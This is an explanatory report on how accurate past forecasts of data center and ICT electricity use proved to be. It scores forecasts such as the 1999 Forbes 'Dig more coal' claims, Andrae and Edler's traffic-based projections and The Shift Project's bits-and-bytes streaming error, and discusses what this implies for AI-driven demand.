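# How accurate past forecasts of computing energy use were, and what that implies for AI

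## What do these forecasts predict, and how can they be checked?

Forecasts of computing energy use predict how much electricity computers, networks and data centers will use in a future year. A data center is a building, or a separate part of one, that houses servers and the storage, network equipment, cooling and power supplies they depend on. Researchers, banks, consultancies and technology companies have published these forecasts since the 1990s. Governments and power companies use them to plan because power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

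Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than a hundred publications for 4E, a program on energy-efficient equipment that governments run under the auspices of the International Energy Agency. Projections of the electricity the world's data centers would use in 2030 ranged from just over 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) to nearly 8,000. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and is the usual unit for the yearly electricity use of a country or an industry. Some of that spread is forecasting error, but forecasts with similar titles can also measure different things. Checking a forecast therefore starts with finding out what it counts.

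### Scopes and units

The narrowest commonly cited figure covers only the electricity used by AI servers, most of which contain accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written at Congress's request by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research laboratory, estimates that these servers used about 40 TWh in the United States in 2023, before cooling. Its estimate for all US data centers that year, including cooling, is 176 TWh. Neither number includes cryptocurrency mining, which runs on different hardware. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, put mining at about 70 TWh. A news report could therefore give 40, 176 or about 246 TWh for the same country and year, depending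 on whether it counts AI servers alone, all data centers, or data centers plus mining.

The widest scope, information and communication technology (ICT), adds networks and users' own devices. Kamiya and Coroamă report that, according to a Chinese government research center, the country's digital industry used 370 TWh in 2022, of which data centers used 76.6 TWh. An accurate forecast for the whole digital industry would look almost five times too high if it were checked against the data center figure.

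Analysts also define the AI category differently. Some count only Nvidia's chips, others count every accelerator, and others add a share of the ordinary processors that run finished AI models. Percentages depend on which total is used. In the reference projection for 2030 in LBNL's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), AI servers use 84% of server electricity but 55% of data center electricity, because the second total also includes storage, networks and the building. Some totals cover only some data centers. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reported a Harvard-led estimate of roughly 82 TWh a year for 403 US data centers. That is less than half of LBNL's national figure, but the two are consistent because the Harvard-led estimate doesn't cover the whole country's data centers.

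Energy also differs from capacity. Terawatt-hours measure electricity used over a period. Gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) measure a rate of use, or the highest rate that a connection can carry. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year (8,760 hours) is 8.76 TWh. Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, which is an average draw of 74 GW (649 divided by 8.76). Data centers draw less than their grid connections can carry because operators keep spare equipment and leave room for maintenance. LBNL assumes that they use 50% of the connected capacity on average, so 649 TWh requires 148 GW of connections. Multiplying that 148 GW by 8.76 would give almost 1,300 TWh, about twice the projected use.

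LBNL acknowledges that the 50% figure is poorly documented, and other analysts' figures imply different values. The consultancy McKinsey put US data centers at 178 TWh and 25 GW in 2024, which implies 81% utilization. LBNL's 192 TWh for the same year implies 44 GW at 50% utilization. LBNL's energy figure is 8% higher than McKinsey's and its implied capacity is about three quarters higher, presumably because the two sources define capacity differently. Energy use can also change while capacity stays the same. In one LBNL scenario for 2030, the same machines are used more heavily and draw a fifth more electricity through the same connections.

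### The arithmetic underneath

Every forecast of data center electricity, whatever its method, makes a claim about three terms:

**Energy = (service demand ÷ computing efficiency) × PUE**

Service demand is the amount of computing that the machines do in a year, and computing efficiency is the amount they do per kilowatt-hour. Dividing service demand by computing efficiency gives the electricity the computing equipment uses in a year. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so multiplying the equipment's use by PUE gives the building's total.

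PUE is the easiest of the three to understand and the least likely to surprise anyone. LBNL's average for US data centers was 1.6 in 2014 and 1.45 in 2024. A value of 1.45 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead use 45% as much electricity as the computers, or 31% of the total. The ratio cannot fall below 1, which limits further savings. LBNL's models give an average of 1.145 for buildings with AI equipment, and bringing every US data center down to that level would be a one-time saving of 21%. PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use their power, so a hall full of idle servers with excellent cooling has an excellent PUE.

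The other two terms are harder, because both can change very fast and neither has a natural unit. Analysts have measured service demand in data traffic, calculations, server workloads and, lately, AI tasks. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2026 that the energy used per AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. It also found that newer uses, such as generating video or running agents that work through many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. The unit "task" therefore changes from year to year, so a trend in energy per task cannot simply be put into the identity above as though the service had stayed the same.

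### How analysts build the number

A bottom-up model starts from machines. LBNL's version, which Smith and colleagues set out in equations, goes like this:

1. Take yearly **shipments** of servers, accelerators and other equipment from market research firms.
2. Assume a **lifetime**. For AI servers LBNL uses five years.
3. Compute the **installed base**: last year's stock, plus this year's shipments, minus the machines that shipped one lifetime ago.
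4. Estimate the average **power per machine**: power when working times the share of time spent working, plus power when idle times the rest.
5. Multiply the installed base by average power and by 8,760 hours, add up the kinds of equipment, and multiply by **PUE**.

Step four can change the result more than threefold. Take an AI server with a rated power of 10 kilowatts, the maximum on its maker's specification sheet. Suppose it draws 70% of that when working, the middle of the range LBNL used in 2024, and 20% when idle, LBNL's current assumption. If it trains AI models and works 80% of the time, it averages 6 kilowatts. If it answers users' requests (inference) and works 20% of the time, it averages 3 kilowatts. At a PUE of 1.145, a million such servers would use 60 TWh a year in the first case and 30 TWh in the second. An analyst who assumed that the servers always drew their rated power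 would get 100 TWh.

The inputs behind that spread are uncertain. The 20% idle figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but industry experts told LBNL that idle power in commercial AI service might reach 50% of the rating. LBNL's 2024 report assumed 40% utilization for inference. LBNL later cut that assumption to levels that don't reach 20% until 2030, relying on several industry experts and, as it admits, no verifiable data. Shipment counts are also partly inferred, because market analysts often estimate revenue and divide it by an assumed average price. Still, a bottom-up model builds its estimate from separate inputs, so when the estimate is wrong, one can usually find the input responsible.

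Another approach is to add up the electricity use that companies or countries report. Kamiya and Coroamă call the results aggregated totals. They are accurate where records exist, but they need scaling up to cover those that don't report, and it is hard to tell from them why use has changed.

Proxy extrapolation projects energy use without counting machines. The analyst takes an estimate for a base year, scales it up with the growth of something else, most often data traffic, and adjusts for an assumed yearly gain in efficiency. The method is quick, inexpensive and easy to follow, but the result depends on the gap between two large rates, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If traffic grows by 30% a year and the energy per unit of traffic falls by 15%, energy use grows by 10.5% a year and reaches 2.7 times its starting level after ten years. If energy per unit falls by 25% a year instead,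 total use shrinks by more than a fifth over the same decade. Few people could have said in advance which of those efficiency rates was right. A deeper problem is that traffic need not track electricity use. A server can move far more data at nearly the same power, and training an AI model can use an enormous amount of power while sending no data to users.

Bottom-up models lose much of their advantage when used for forecasting. According to LBNL, accelerator orders indicate demand six months to two years ahead, and beyond that its modelers also rely on projected growth. They estimated server shipments in 2030 by linearly extrapolating the growth rates from 2024 to 2029. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead.

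Strictly, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario is a projection of what would happen if stated assumptions held. LBNL's 2026 report contains a reference case, four scenarios that each change one assumption or a related pair, and an outer range that moves all of those assumptions in the same direction at once. All of these assume that current trends continue without technical breakthroughs, new regulation or shortages of grid power. A scenario is not wrong merely because its assumptions failed. But planners and journalists treat a report's central case as a forecast, and it is fair to score it as one if the publisher presents it as the best reading of current evidence. It is fairer to judge the outlying scenarios by whether their assumptions were reasonable when the analysts chose them.

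### What operators report

Power companies meter data centers' electricity use to bill them, but most of the readings do not reach public statistics in a usable form. Most governments count data centers under commercial buildings, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. Ireland is one of the exceptions that have a national figure, and Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that data centers used 21% of its electricity in 2023.

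Company reports fill part of the gap. Most large operators publish a yearly electricity total, but it covers the whole company, so Amazon's figure can include warehouses and grocery stores. In *Information Is Power*, a 2026 paper for the think tank ARI, Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators of AI data centers. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately, and only Google had disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Data centers made up 98% of Meta's electricity use in 2023 but 67% of Apple's, so no single percentage can be used to estimate the data center share for companies that don't report it. Developers do state a peak demand, in megawatts or gigawatts, when they apply for a grid connection, but that doesn't show how much energy the site will use.

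The United States is moving toward surveying data centers' energy use nationally. In March 2026 EIA launched a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia. On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of every data center of 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News, in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), put the number of respondents at about 1,400. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reported that the survey, Form EIA-872, would begin in 2027 and would treat a campus with shared power and cooling as a reporting site. It also reported that on December 1 Congress passed a bill directing EIA to add computing sites to an existing form, and that federal regulators had approved a register of customers that draw 50 megawatts or more. The proposed survey may still change, since public comment is open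 until January 26, 2027.

Until such a survey runs, there is no mandatory national count, and the first one will not cover earlier years. Every forecast for a year up to 2025 can therefore be checked only against a modeled estimate of energy use.

### Reconstructing the past

An outcome estimate is a later, better-informed estimate of past electricity use that can be used to score a forecast. The most thorough one for a single year is Kamiya and Coroamă's for 2023, which uses three methods to estimate the world total.

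The first reviewed other people's global estimates. Its two authors independently graded every study for quality, then settled their differences. They had wanted to use objective criteria but gave up because the studies' methods and data varied too much for a fixed scheme. Estimates from the studies they graded "high" ranged from 210 to 440 TWh, and the base cases averaged 335 TWh.

For the second, they added up figures from the best regional and national studies: 125–200 TWh for North America, 105–180 for Asia and the Pacific, 55–80 for Europe and 5–10 for everywhere else. The total is 290–470 TWh, with a central estimate of 360.

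The third estimate started with the electricity use reported by 60 large operators. They used 320 TWh in total, of which the paper attributed about 200 TWh to data centers. It assumed that these operators made up 70–90% of two markets, hyperscale data centers (the very large facilities of companies such as Google and Microsoft) and colocation centers (which rent space to many customers). Scaling up to the full markets gave 220–285 TWh. The paper then added 71 TWh for firms' own traditional data centers, assuming their use had not changed since 2018, and 10–20 TWh for the remainder. The total was 300–380 TWh, with a central value of 340 TWh, and the paper adopted this range as its overall estimate.

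The three routes give similar totals of 335, 360 and 340 TWh, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 71 TWh in the company route comes from a 2020 bottom-up model by Eric Masanet and colleagues. That model extends LBNL's US model to the world, and it is also one of the "high" studies in the first route. The regional sum also uses LBNL's later work. Still, the company route rests largely on reported electricity use, which would be hard to reconcile with a true figure of, say, 700 TWh. An error of 15% in either direction would not be surprising.

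LBNL has revised one of its own estimates by about that much. In 2016 it estimated that US data centers had used 70 TWh in 2014, and its 2024 report lowered that figure to about 60. Shehabi and colleagues explain that updated records showed slightly fewer servers shipped, and that more of those servers than they had thought were in small facilities and did little work. They had also projected the power of the largest machines from a trend that real products did not follow. They lowered their estimate of PUE too, in part because their new cooling model assumes that equipment runs as designed, which may make real buildings look more efficient than they are.

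Two years later, a new estimate again changed the figure for a past year. Smith and colleagues estimated that use in 2024 was 192 TWh, 14% more than in 2023. That implies about 168 TWh for 2023, down from the earlier estimate of 176 TWh. The revision was mainly due to lower reported GPU shipments and new assumptions about inference servers.

World figures for the 2010s are less certain. The Masanet model gives 205 TWh for 2018. The Borderstep Institute, a German research group, estimated 310–330 TWh for the same year by scaling up detailed data that came mainly from Europe. Both figures exclude cryptocurrency. Kamiya and Coroamă graded Masanet's study higher than Borderstep's. The lower figure also fits better with a 2024 study by Jens Malmodin and colleagues, who estimated 223 TWh for 2020 using data from operators that they believed to cover about half of the world's data centers. This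 evidence favors the lower series but doesn't prove it correct.

The table gives the outcome estimates to score against. All of them exclude cryptocurrency.

| Data centers in | Year | Outcome estimate (TWh) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2000–2005 | roughly doubled | Shehabi and colleagues |
| United States | 2006 | 61 | LBNL's 2007 report, in Shehabi and colleagues |
| United States | 2014–2016 | about 60 a year | Shehabi and colleagues |
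| United States | 2018 | 76 | Shehabi and colleagues |
| United States | 2023 | about 168 (earlier: 176) | derived from Smith and colleagues |
| United States | 2024 | 192 | Smith and colleagues |
| United States | 2025 | about 234, partly projected | derived from Smith and colleagues |
| World | 2010 | 194 | Masanet's model, in Kamiya and Coroamă |
| World | 2018 | 205 | Masanet's model, in Kamiya and Coroamă |
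| World | 2020 | 223 | Malmodin's study, in Kamiya and Coroamă |
| World | 2023 | 300–380, center 340 | Kamiya and Coroamă |
| World | 2024 | about 415 | derived from IEA |
| World | 2025 | 485 | IEA |

The world column combines figures from four sources, so growth from one row to the next can reflect a change of method. The figure rises 22% from 340 TWh in 2023 to 415 TWh in 2024, and some of that may come from the change of source. The table covers only data centers, so only the data center component of an ICT forecast can be compared with it.

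### Three scores

The simplest score is the forecast divided by the outcome. A score of 1 means the forecast was exact, 2 means it was double the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. Uncertainty about the outcome makes the score uncertain too. A forecast of 400 TWh for the world in 2023 scores anywhere from 1.05 to 1.33, a range too wide to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one. A forecast of 1,200 TWh scores between 3.2 and 4, and would still be far too high after any plausible revision of the outcome.

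A steady error in the growth rate compounds, so the ratio of forecast to actual energy use makes longer forecasts look worse. A forecast that overstates growth by about five percentage points a year has a ratio near 1.3 after five years and 1.6 after ten. This report therefore also scores each forecast by its growth-rate error, which is the yearly growth rate it implied minus the actual rate.

The two can point in opposite directions. In 2021 the equipment maker Schneider Electric estimated that the world's data centers had used 341 TWh in 2020 and projected 429 TWh for 2023. Against a central outcome of 340 the projection scores 1.26, about a quarter too high. But it implied growth of 8% a year, while the table's figures for 2020 and 2023 imply 15%. Schneider had started far too high and expected far too little growth, and the errors partly cancelled. On the ratio alone one would conclude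 that its analysts had overestimated the boom. (The splice between sources inflates the 15% somewhat, perhaps. Even with the top of the IEA's range for 2020, which was 250 TWh, growth comes to 11%.)

The last score applies to forecasts that gave a range, and measures whether the outcome fell inside it. It means little without the width of the range, because a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome, and most publishers don't say how likely the outcome is to fall within theirs. Even a wide range can miss, as it did for the studies that Kamiya and Coroamă graded lowest, all of them proxy extrapolations. Together they covered 480 to 2,000 TWh for 2023, and the outcome was below 480 TWh.

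## Why were the most quoted forecasts far too high?

Overestimates this large predate every study that Kamiya and Coroamă graded. The first famous one was "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", which the columnist Peter Huber and the analyst Mark Mills published in Forbes in May 1999. They wrote that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that computers and chips of every kind used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade.

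*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprinted the article and the argument it started. Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, pointed out that the numbers came from a report Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal association. That was a good reason to check the numbers, though it didn't show they were wrong.

### Mills's machines

Mills's bottom-up model gave 295 TWh for the internet. Because he listed his inputs, other people could test them one at a time. Jonathan Koomey's group at LBNL did so that December and arrived at 36 TWh (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999, *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*).

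| Category | Mills (TWh) | LBNL (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW per machine, not 250 |
| Other web servers | 52 | 2.1 | a fifth as many servers, 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | a phone company's figure for energy per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W, and 7 hours a week online, not 12 |
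| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 50 to 300 W, not 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, not 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The largest error concerned mainframes. Mills took their number from an industry handbook that counted any computer costing more than $350,000. He assumed that each one drew 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 for cooling. One of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which LBNL had just installed, drew 150 kilowatts, only slightly more than Mills assumed for an ordinary mainframe before cooling. Koomey and colleagues started from a current IBM mainframe with a maximum rating of about 6.4 kilowatts. They halved that to get typical use, multiplied by four to allow for attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling, which gave 19.2 kilowatts.

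Mills mistook a count of websites for a count of smaller web servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. His estimate of 1,000 watts for a PC and its accessories was also far above what LBNL measured. A recent PC averaged about 40 watts and a typical monitor used 90, and LBNL allowed 200 in total to be safe.

Mills defended the 1,000-watt figure by saying that he had assumed only 12 hours of use a week. Many PCs stayed on for 50 hours or more, he wrote, and 50 hours at 200 to 300 watts uses about the same energy. His arithmetic is right, but he was estimating the internet's electricity use, and surveys found that people spent between 2 and 12 hours a week online, with the other hours going to letters, accounts and games.

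Some of LBNL's replacement figures were also guesses, such as five websites per server. But where the group was unsure, it mostly chose values that favored Mills's estimate, and the consultancy Arthur D. Little later reached similar results. Mills's total of 295 TWh, or 8% of US electricity, was about eight times too high compared with LBNL's 36 TWh, or about 1%.

In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) traced the 13% figure to a misreading of a paper from Koomey's own group. Mills took five percentage points from that paper and added them to his own eight. *Sorry, Wrong Number* put the true share for all office and network equipment at about 3%.

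The best evidence Mills cited to Lovins was a government survey, which found that computers in commercial buildings used 4% of the national electricity supply in 1995. His own model gave 6% for all computers that year. These figures suggest that 3% may be a little low. But a jump from 6% to 13% in four years should have raised growth in national electricity use, and that growth was slower in 1996–2000 than in the four years before, even though the economy grew faster.

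The forecast that computing would use half the grid's electricity had no model behind it. Mills argued that spending on information technology was growing so fast that it would outweigh any gain in efficiency. Koomey and colleagues calculated that if total US electricity use grew by 3.5% a year, in line with what Mills expected, the forecast required computing to add 180 TWh every year for 11 years and all other electricity use to fall by over 15%. Under the government's slower growth forecast, all other use would have to fall by a third while the number of households rose by 12%.

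By 2008 data centers were approaching 2% of US electricity use, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. The Forbes forecast of 50% also covered networks and users' devices, so comparing it directly with that 2% would be unfair. But even if all computing had reached 10% by 2010, a generous assumption, the forecast would have been five times the actual share. Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, estimates that US data centers use 4.7% of the country's electricity, even after the AI boom began. US coal-fired generation, meanwhile, fell by nearly two thirds between 1999 and 2023.

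Mills returned to the theme in a 2013 report, *The Cloud Begins with Coal*. The blog post *Global internet power begins with coal* (2019) reproduces its main estimate, that the world's ICT used about 1,500 TWh a year, or nearly 10% of world electricity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that defends the technology industry's environmental record, put the share at about 4% in 2020. Some of that gap may come from differences in what was counted. Corcoran and Andrae, also writing in 2013, estimated 7.4% for 2012, but they included televisions.

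Newspapers repeated the claim that a smartphone's share of network electricity was more than a refrigerator uses. In *The electricity used by iPhones and refrigerators, take two*, Koomey recalled that Mills and Huber had said the same in 2000 about the Palm VII, a wireless organizer. He and several colleagues had checked the Palm VII claim and found the estimate 2,000 times too high.

### Traffic in place of electricity

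Extrapolating energy use from data traffic requires a reliable figure for the energy used per gigabyte, and for years nobody had one. Kamiya and Coroamă compare an estimate of 136 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, which Koomey and others published in 2004, with one of 0.0064, which Baliga and others published in 2011. The first is more than 20,000 times the second. Improvements in equipment over those seven years explain roughly a factor of ten. The rest came from differences in what each study counted and assumed, and from their methods. The 2004 study worked top-down, which led to an overestimate, while the 2011 study worked bottom-up, which led to an underestimate. Surprisingly, the higher figure comes from a study written to rebut Forbes.

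Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, two researchers at Huawei in Sweden, made the best-known forecast based on data traffic. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), they multiplied the traffic of the world's data centers by the energy used per unit of traffic, which they assumed would fall each year as efficiency improved. They ran a best, an expected and a worst case. In the worst case, data centers alone would use nearly 8,000 TWh in 2030, and all communication technology could use as much as 51% of the world's electricity.

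The table compares their data center figures with the outcome estimates. A tilde marks a value calculated by assuming steady growth between two published values, so scores based on it are approximate.

| Year | Best (TWh) | Expected (TWh) | Worst (TWh) | Outcome (TWh) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 345 | ~780 | 1,200 | 223 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.4 |
| 2025 | ~630 | ~1,520 | ~3,100 | 485 | 1.3, 3.1, 6.4 |
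| 2030 | 1,140 | 2,967 | nearly 8,000 | | |

Even the best case was too high in both years, though the top of the forecast range was more than three times the bottom. Much of the error was in the starting estimate. The expected case had data centers using 397 TWh in 2015, the year of publication, while Jens Malmodin and a colleague, working largely from operators' own records, later estimated 220 TWh. The rest of the error came from the growth rate, which Andrae and Edler expected to be about 14% a year. Actual growth was close to zero from 2015 to 2020 but averaged about 8% a year over the ten years to 2025, so their growth-rate error shrank from about 14 percentage points to 6.

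Traffic is a poor stand-in for a data center's electricity use, which depends mainly on how much its servers compute and, to a lesser extent, on how much data they store. Neither has a fixed relation to how much data leaves the building. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) reports that global internet traffic rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2018 while data center storage capacity rose 25-fold. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports that the number of applications running on servers rose 6.5-fold and electricity use rose 6%. An analyst could have got a different forecast from each of these three measures of service demand.

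A forecaster starting from the traffic figure would have reached the right answer only by assuming that energy per unit of traffic would fall by about 25% a year for eight years. Forecasts that assumed much slower gains missed most of the decade's improvement in efficiency.

Network energy use is also only loosely linked to traffic. Masanet, in UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls*, compares data with passengers on a train. Most of the energy moves the train, so doubling the passengers doesn't double the energy. Network equipment likewise draws most of its power whether or not anyone is sending data. Dividing a network's total energy by its traffic gives a valid average, but multiplying that average by next year's traffic wrongly assumes that energy use rises in proportion to traffic.

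Andrae and Edler said the worst case would occur if efficiency improved too little, and they expected renewable generation to exceed the demand of all networks and data centers until 2030. Kamiya and Coroamă fault them for not asking who would build the power plants to generate 8,000 TWh, or whether people would still buy digital services at the prices that so much electricity use would imply.

Andrae then revised his 2030 projection more than once. One 2019 paper cut it to 974 TWh, while another from the same year gave 1,929 TWh. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, published in 2020, he settled on an expected case of 974 TWh, a third of the original projection, and a best case of 366 TWh.

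Andrae's revised projection of 974 TWh for 2030 is within 3% of the IEA's 2025 projection of roughly 945 TWh, which *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) uses as a benchmark for its own model. This agreement doesn't show that either projection is right, and the two assume different growth paths. Andrae's revised case had data centers using 299 TWh in 2020, a third more than estimates of actual use, and 412 TWh in 2025, 15% less than those estimates. It went from too high to too low because he expected growth of under 7% a year over that period, while the estimates show about 17%. His model then needs growth of almost 19% a year from 2025 to reach 974 TWh in 2030. The IEA's projection starts from a higher base and needs about 14%.

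The reasoning differs too. Andrae was still projecting from traffic, while the present growth comes largely from AI servers, whose power use has little to do with traffic. He also published estimates of 366, 974, 1,929, 2,967 and 8,000 TWh for the same year, so there was a good chance that one of them would be close. The match is therefore mostly coincidence. Andrae deserves some credit, though, for criticizing other analysts in the 2020 paper for overestimating future savings and assuming that chips would keep improving at the historical rate forever. That was a minority view in a decade of flat demand, and the growth since 2018 is at least consistent with it.

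### Twelve percent a year from 2008

Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi of McMaster University used an even simpler method in 2018. They took another group's estimate of data center electricity use in 2008 and increased it by 12% a year until 2040, basing that rate on a market research firm's projection. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, this gave 704 TWh in 2017, 990 in 2020, 3,070 in 2030 and 9,550 in 2040.

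Belkhir and Elmeligi's figure for 2020 was 4.4 times the estimated outcome. Continuing at their growth rate of 12% a year gives about 1,745 TWh for 2025, 3.6 times the estimated outcome. By that ratio alone, this is one of the worst forecasts on record. But their growth rate was about right for the years after they published. World data center use rose from about 205 TWh in 2018 to 485 TWh in 2025, or 13% a year. The change of source between those two estimates may inflate that rate a little. Kamiya and Coroamă put growth from 2018 to 2023 at 8–13% a year.

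The forecasters overestimated how much electricity was already being used. Their figure of 704 TWh for 2017 was the ninth year of an extrapolation at 12% a year, but use had barely grown in most of those years. Better evidence was already available. In 2017 the IEA had published a bottom-up estimate of 194 TWh for 2014, a year for which the 12% curve gives about 500 TWh. If they had restarted their curve from a current estimate, they would have produced one of the better forecasts of the decade, though more by luck than by method, since nothing in the data up to 2017 pointed to 12% growth.

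### Bytes for bits

In 2019 The Shift Project, a French think tank, used Andrae and Edler's model with some updated assumptions. It estimated that data centers used 559–593 TWh of electricity in 2017, more than twice the actual amount, and forecast 760–2,040 TWh for 2025. After two revisions, its forecast for 2025 was 556–656 TWh, which is 1.1 to 1.4 times the actual amount.

Far more people heard about its figure for streaming video. The Shift Project estimated that an hour of viewing caused 3.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, and news outlets reported that half an hour of Netflix was as bad as driving almost four miles. George Kamiya, later one of the authors of the 2025 review, published a correction through the IEA and the website Carbon Brief. ITIF's *Beyond the Energy Techlash* (2020) sets out the errors he found:

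- **Data rate.** The Shift Project assumed 3 megabytes per second where 3 megabits would have been reasonable. A byte is eight bits, so this came to 24 megabits per second. Ultra-high-definition video needs about 16, and the world average was about 4.
- **Energy per gigabyte.** The figures for data centers were 7 to 18 times too high, and those for networks 6 to 17 times.
- **Devices.** The Shift Project assumed that everyone watched on phones and laptops. Because televisions use much more power, this made the devices' share 4 to 7 times too low.

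The low figure for devices offset only a little of the overestimates elsewhere. The Shift Project's model implied that streaming used 6.1 kilowatt-hours per hour, while the IEA's analysis gave 0.12 to 0.24. The IEA estimated emissions at 0.08 kilograms an hour, a fortieth of The Shift Project's original figure.

In June 2020 the Shift Project acknowledged that it had confused bits and bytes. Popular Science's *The link between your internet use and carbon footprint* reports that correcting the mistake brought the estimate down to about 0.4 kilograms. The mistake therefore accounts for a factor of eight. A further factor of five remains, mostly from the outdated energy figures that came with the model. Someone could have caught the problem without finding either cause, by comparing the estimate with the electricity used by all the world's data centers, which was about 205 TWh a year. Netflix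 viewers watched about 165 million hours a day, which at 6.1 kilowatt-hours per hour of video makes 370 TWh a year for one company's videos.

### Bitcoin and two degrees

In 2018 Camilo Mora and colleagues published "Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C" in *Nature Climate Change*. Bitcoin miners run the computers that secure the currency's record of transactions, and they earn new bitcoins and fees in return. The paper tied future emissions to the number of transactions and assumed that people would adopt bitcoin as quickly as they had adopted other successful technologies.

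In the median scenario, transactions rose from 104 million in 2017 to 11 billion in 2020, more than a hundredfold. ITIF reports that they had been growing by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 a year, which would have meant an increase of between 2 and 12 times over three years. The network also can't handle 11 billion transactions a year, because it processes about seven a second, or some 220 million a year.

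Critics replied in the same journal, objecting to the projected growth in transactions and to the assumption that neither mining hardware nor the carbon intensity of electricity would improve before 2100. Mining chips had become about a million times more efficient since 2009, and the carbon intensity of the world's electricity had fallen by about 9% between 2010 and 2018.

The objection about hardware is weaker than it seems, because more efficient chips don't by themselves reduce the electricity that mining uses. Bitcoin's software makes the calculations harder as miners add computing power. Miners' earnings limit their electricity use, since they won't keep spending more on power than they earn. A more basic problem with the paper is that it estimates electricity use from the number of transactions. A miner uses the same energy to add a nearly empty block of transactions as a full one,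 so transactions are an even worse basis for the estimate than data traffic is.

The IEA estimated that bitcoin mining used about 45 TWh in 2018 and caused 0.03–0.06% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. Mining kept growing, and the IEA's world totals for 2022 are 110 TWh higher with cryptocurrency than without it. That is a lot of electricity for one use, but far too little to determine how warm the planet gets. A Newsweek headline from December 2017 was more clearly wrong, saying that bitcoin was on track to consume all of the world's energy by 2020.

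### Four pitfalls

Koomey and Masanet drew up a list of common errors in a 2021 commentary in the journal *Joule*. They named four:

1. **Oversimplifying.** Every model leaves things out, but many forecasts left out improvements in data center efficiency, which mattered more than most of what they kept.
2. **Treating traffic growth as energy growth.** This is the error in Andrae and Edler's model.
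3. **Projecting too far ahead.** In the early 2010s few analysts expected so much computing to move to large cloud data centers, or expected software to let one server do the work of several. Masanet thinks projections can't be accurate beyond a few years.
4. **Generalizing from one part of the system.** The cloud companies' electricity use grew quickly in the 2010s. Anyone who applied their growth rate to all data centers would have missed the shrinking use of the older facilities that they were replacing.

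Koomey and Masanet say they have made some of these mistakes themselves. None of the four mistakes always leads to an overestimate. Leaving out efficiency leads to one when efficiency is improving quickly, as it was in the 2010s. A forecaster who extrapolated the flat part of the curve would have made the third mistake but predicted too little energy use.

The list also leaves out two kinds of error that caused much of the inaccuracy. One is a wrong starting level, which accounts for nearly half of Andrae and Edler's expected error in 2020 and for most of Belkhir and Elmeligi's. The other is simple mistakes, such as counting websites as servers or reading bytes as bits. Better theory wouldn't have prevented those, but scaling the result up to a national or world total and comparing it with a known figure would have exposed them.

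Kamiya and Coroamă found that estimates for 2023 varied widely by method. Studies that relied on extrapolation averaged 790 TWh across all their scenarios, more than twice the review's best estimate of 340 TWh. Bottom-up studies averaged about 390 TWh, and studies that mixed methods about 365 TWh. The type of institution behind a study made little difference, as the lowest-graded of the older studies came from a company, a university and a think tank. Peer review didn't help much either. Kamiya and Coroamă graded five of nine global estimates in peer-reviewed articles low or low-medium.

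Journalists tend to quote the top of a range, so the forecasts that became famous are a biased sample of what analysts were saying. Bottom-up estimates for 2023 were only about 15% too high on average, but few people outside the field have heard of them.

### How the numbers outlived their corrections

Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three editorials and five investment bank reports that repeated the Forbes figures with little or no sign that anyone disagreed. Publications often credited the figures to a different source. USA Today credited the 13% to an electricity industry research institute, and ZDNet credited it to the EIA, which made it look like an official statistic. One manufacturer of power generators considered changing its strategy before someone showed it the measured data.

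USA Today printed a correction giving 3% in October 2000, but Newsweek printed 15% in May 2002. About twenty other stories mentioned the dispute, but some combined the rival numbers into a range. The Associated Press, for example, wrote that the equipment behind the internet used between 1% and 13% of national demand. The 1% matches LBNL's estimate for the internet, while the 13% was Mills's estimate for all computers. Koomey's *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* reports that variants of the claims were still appearing in April 2010.

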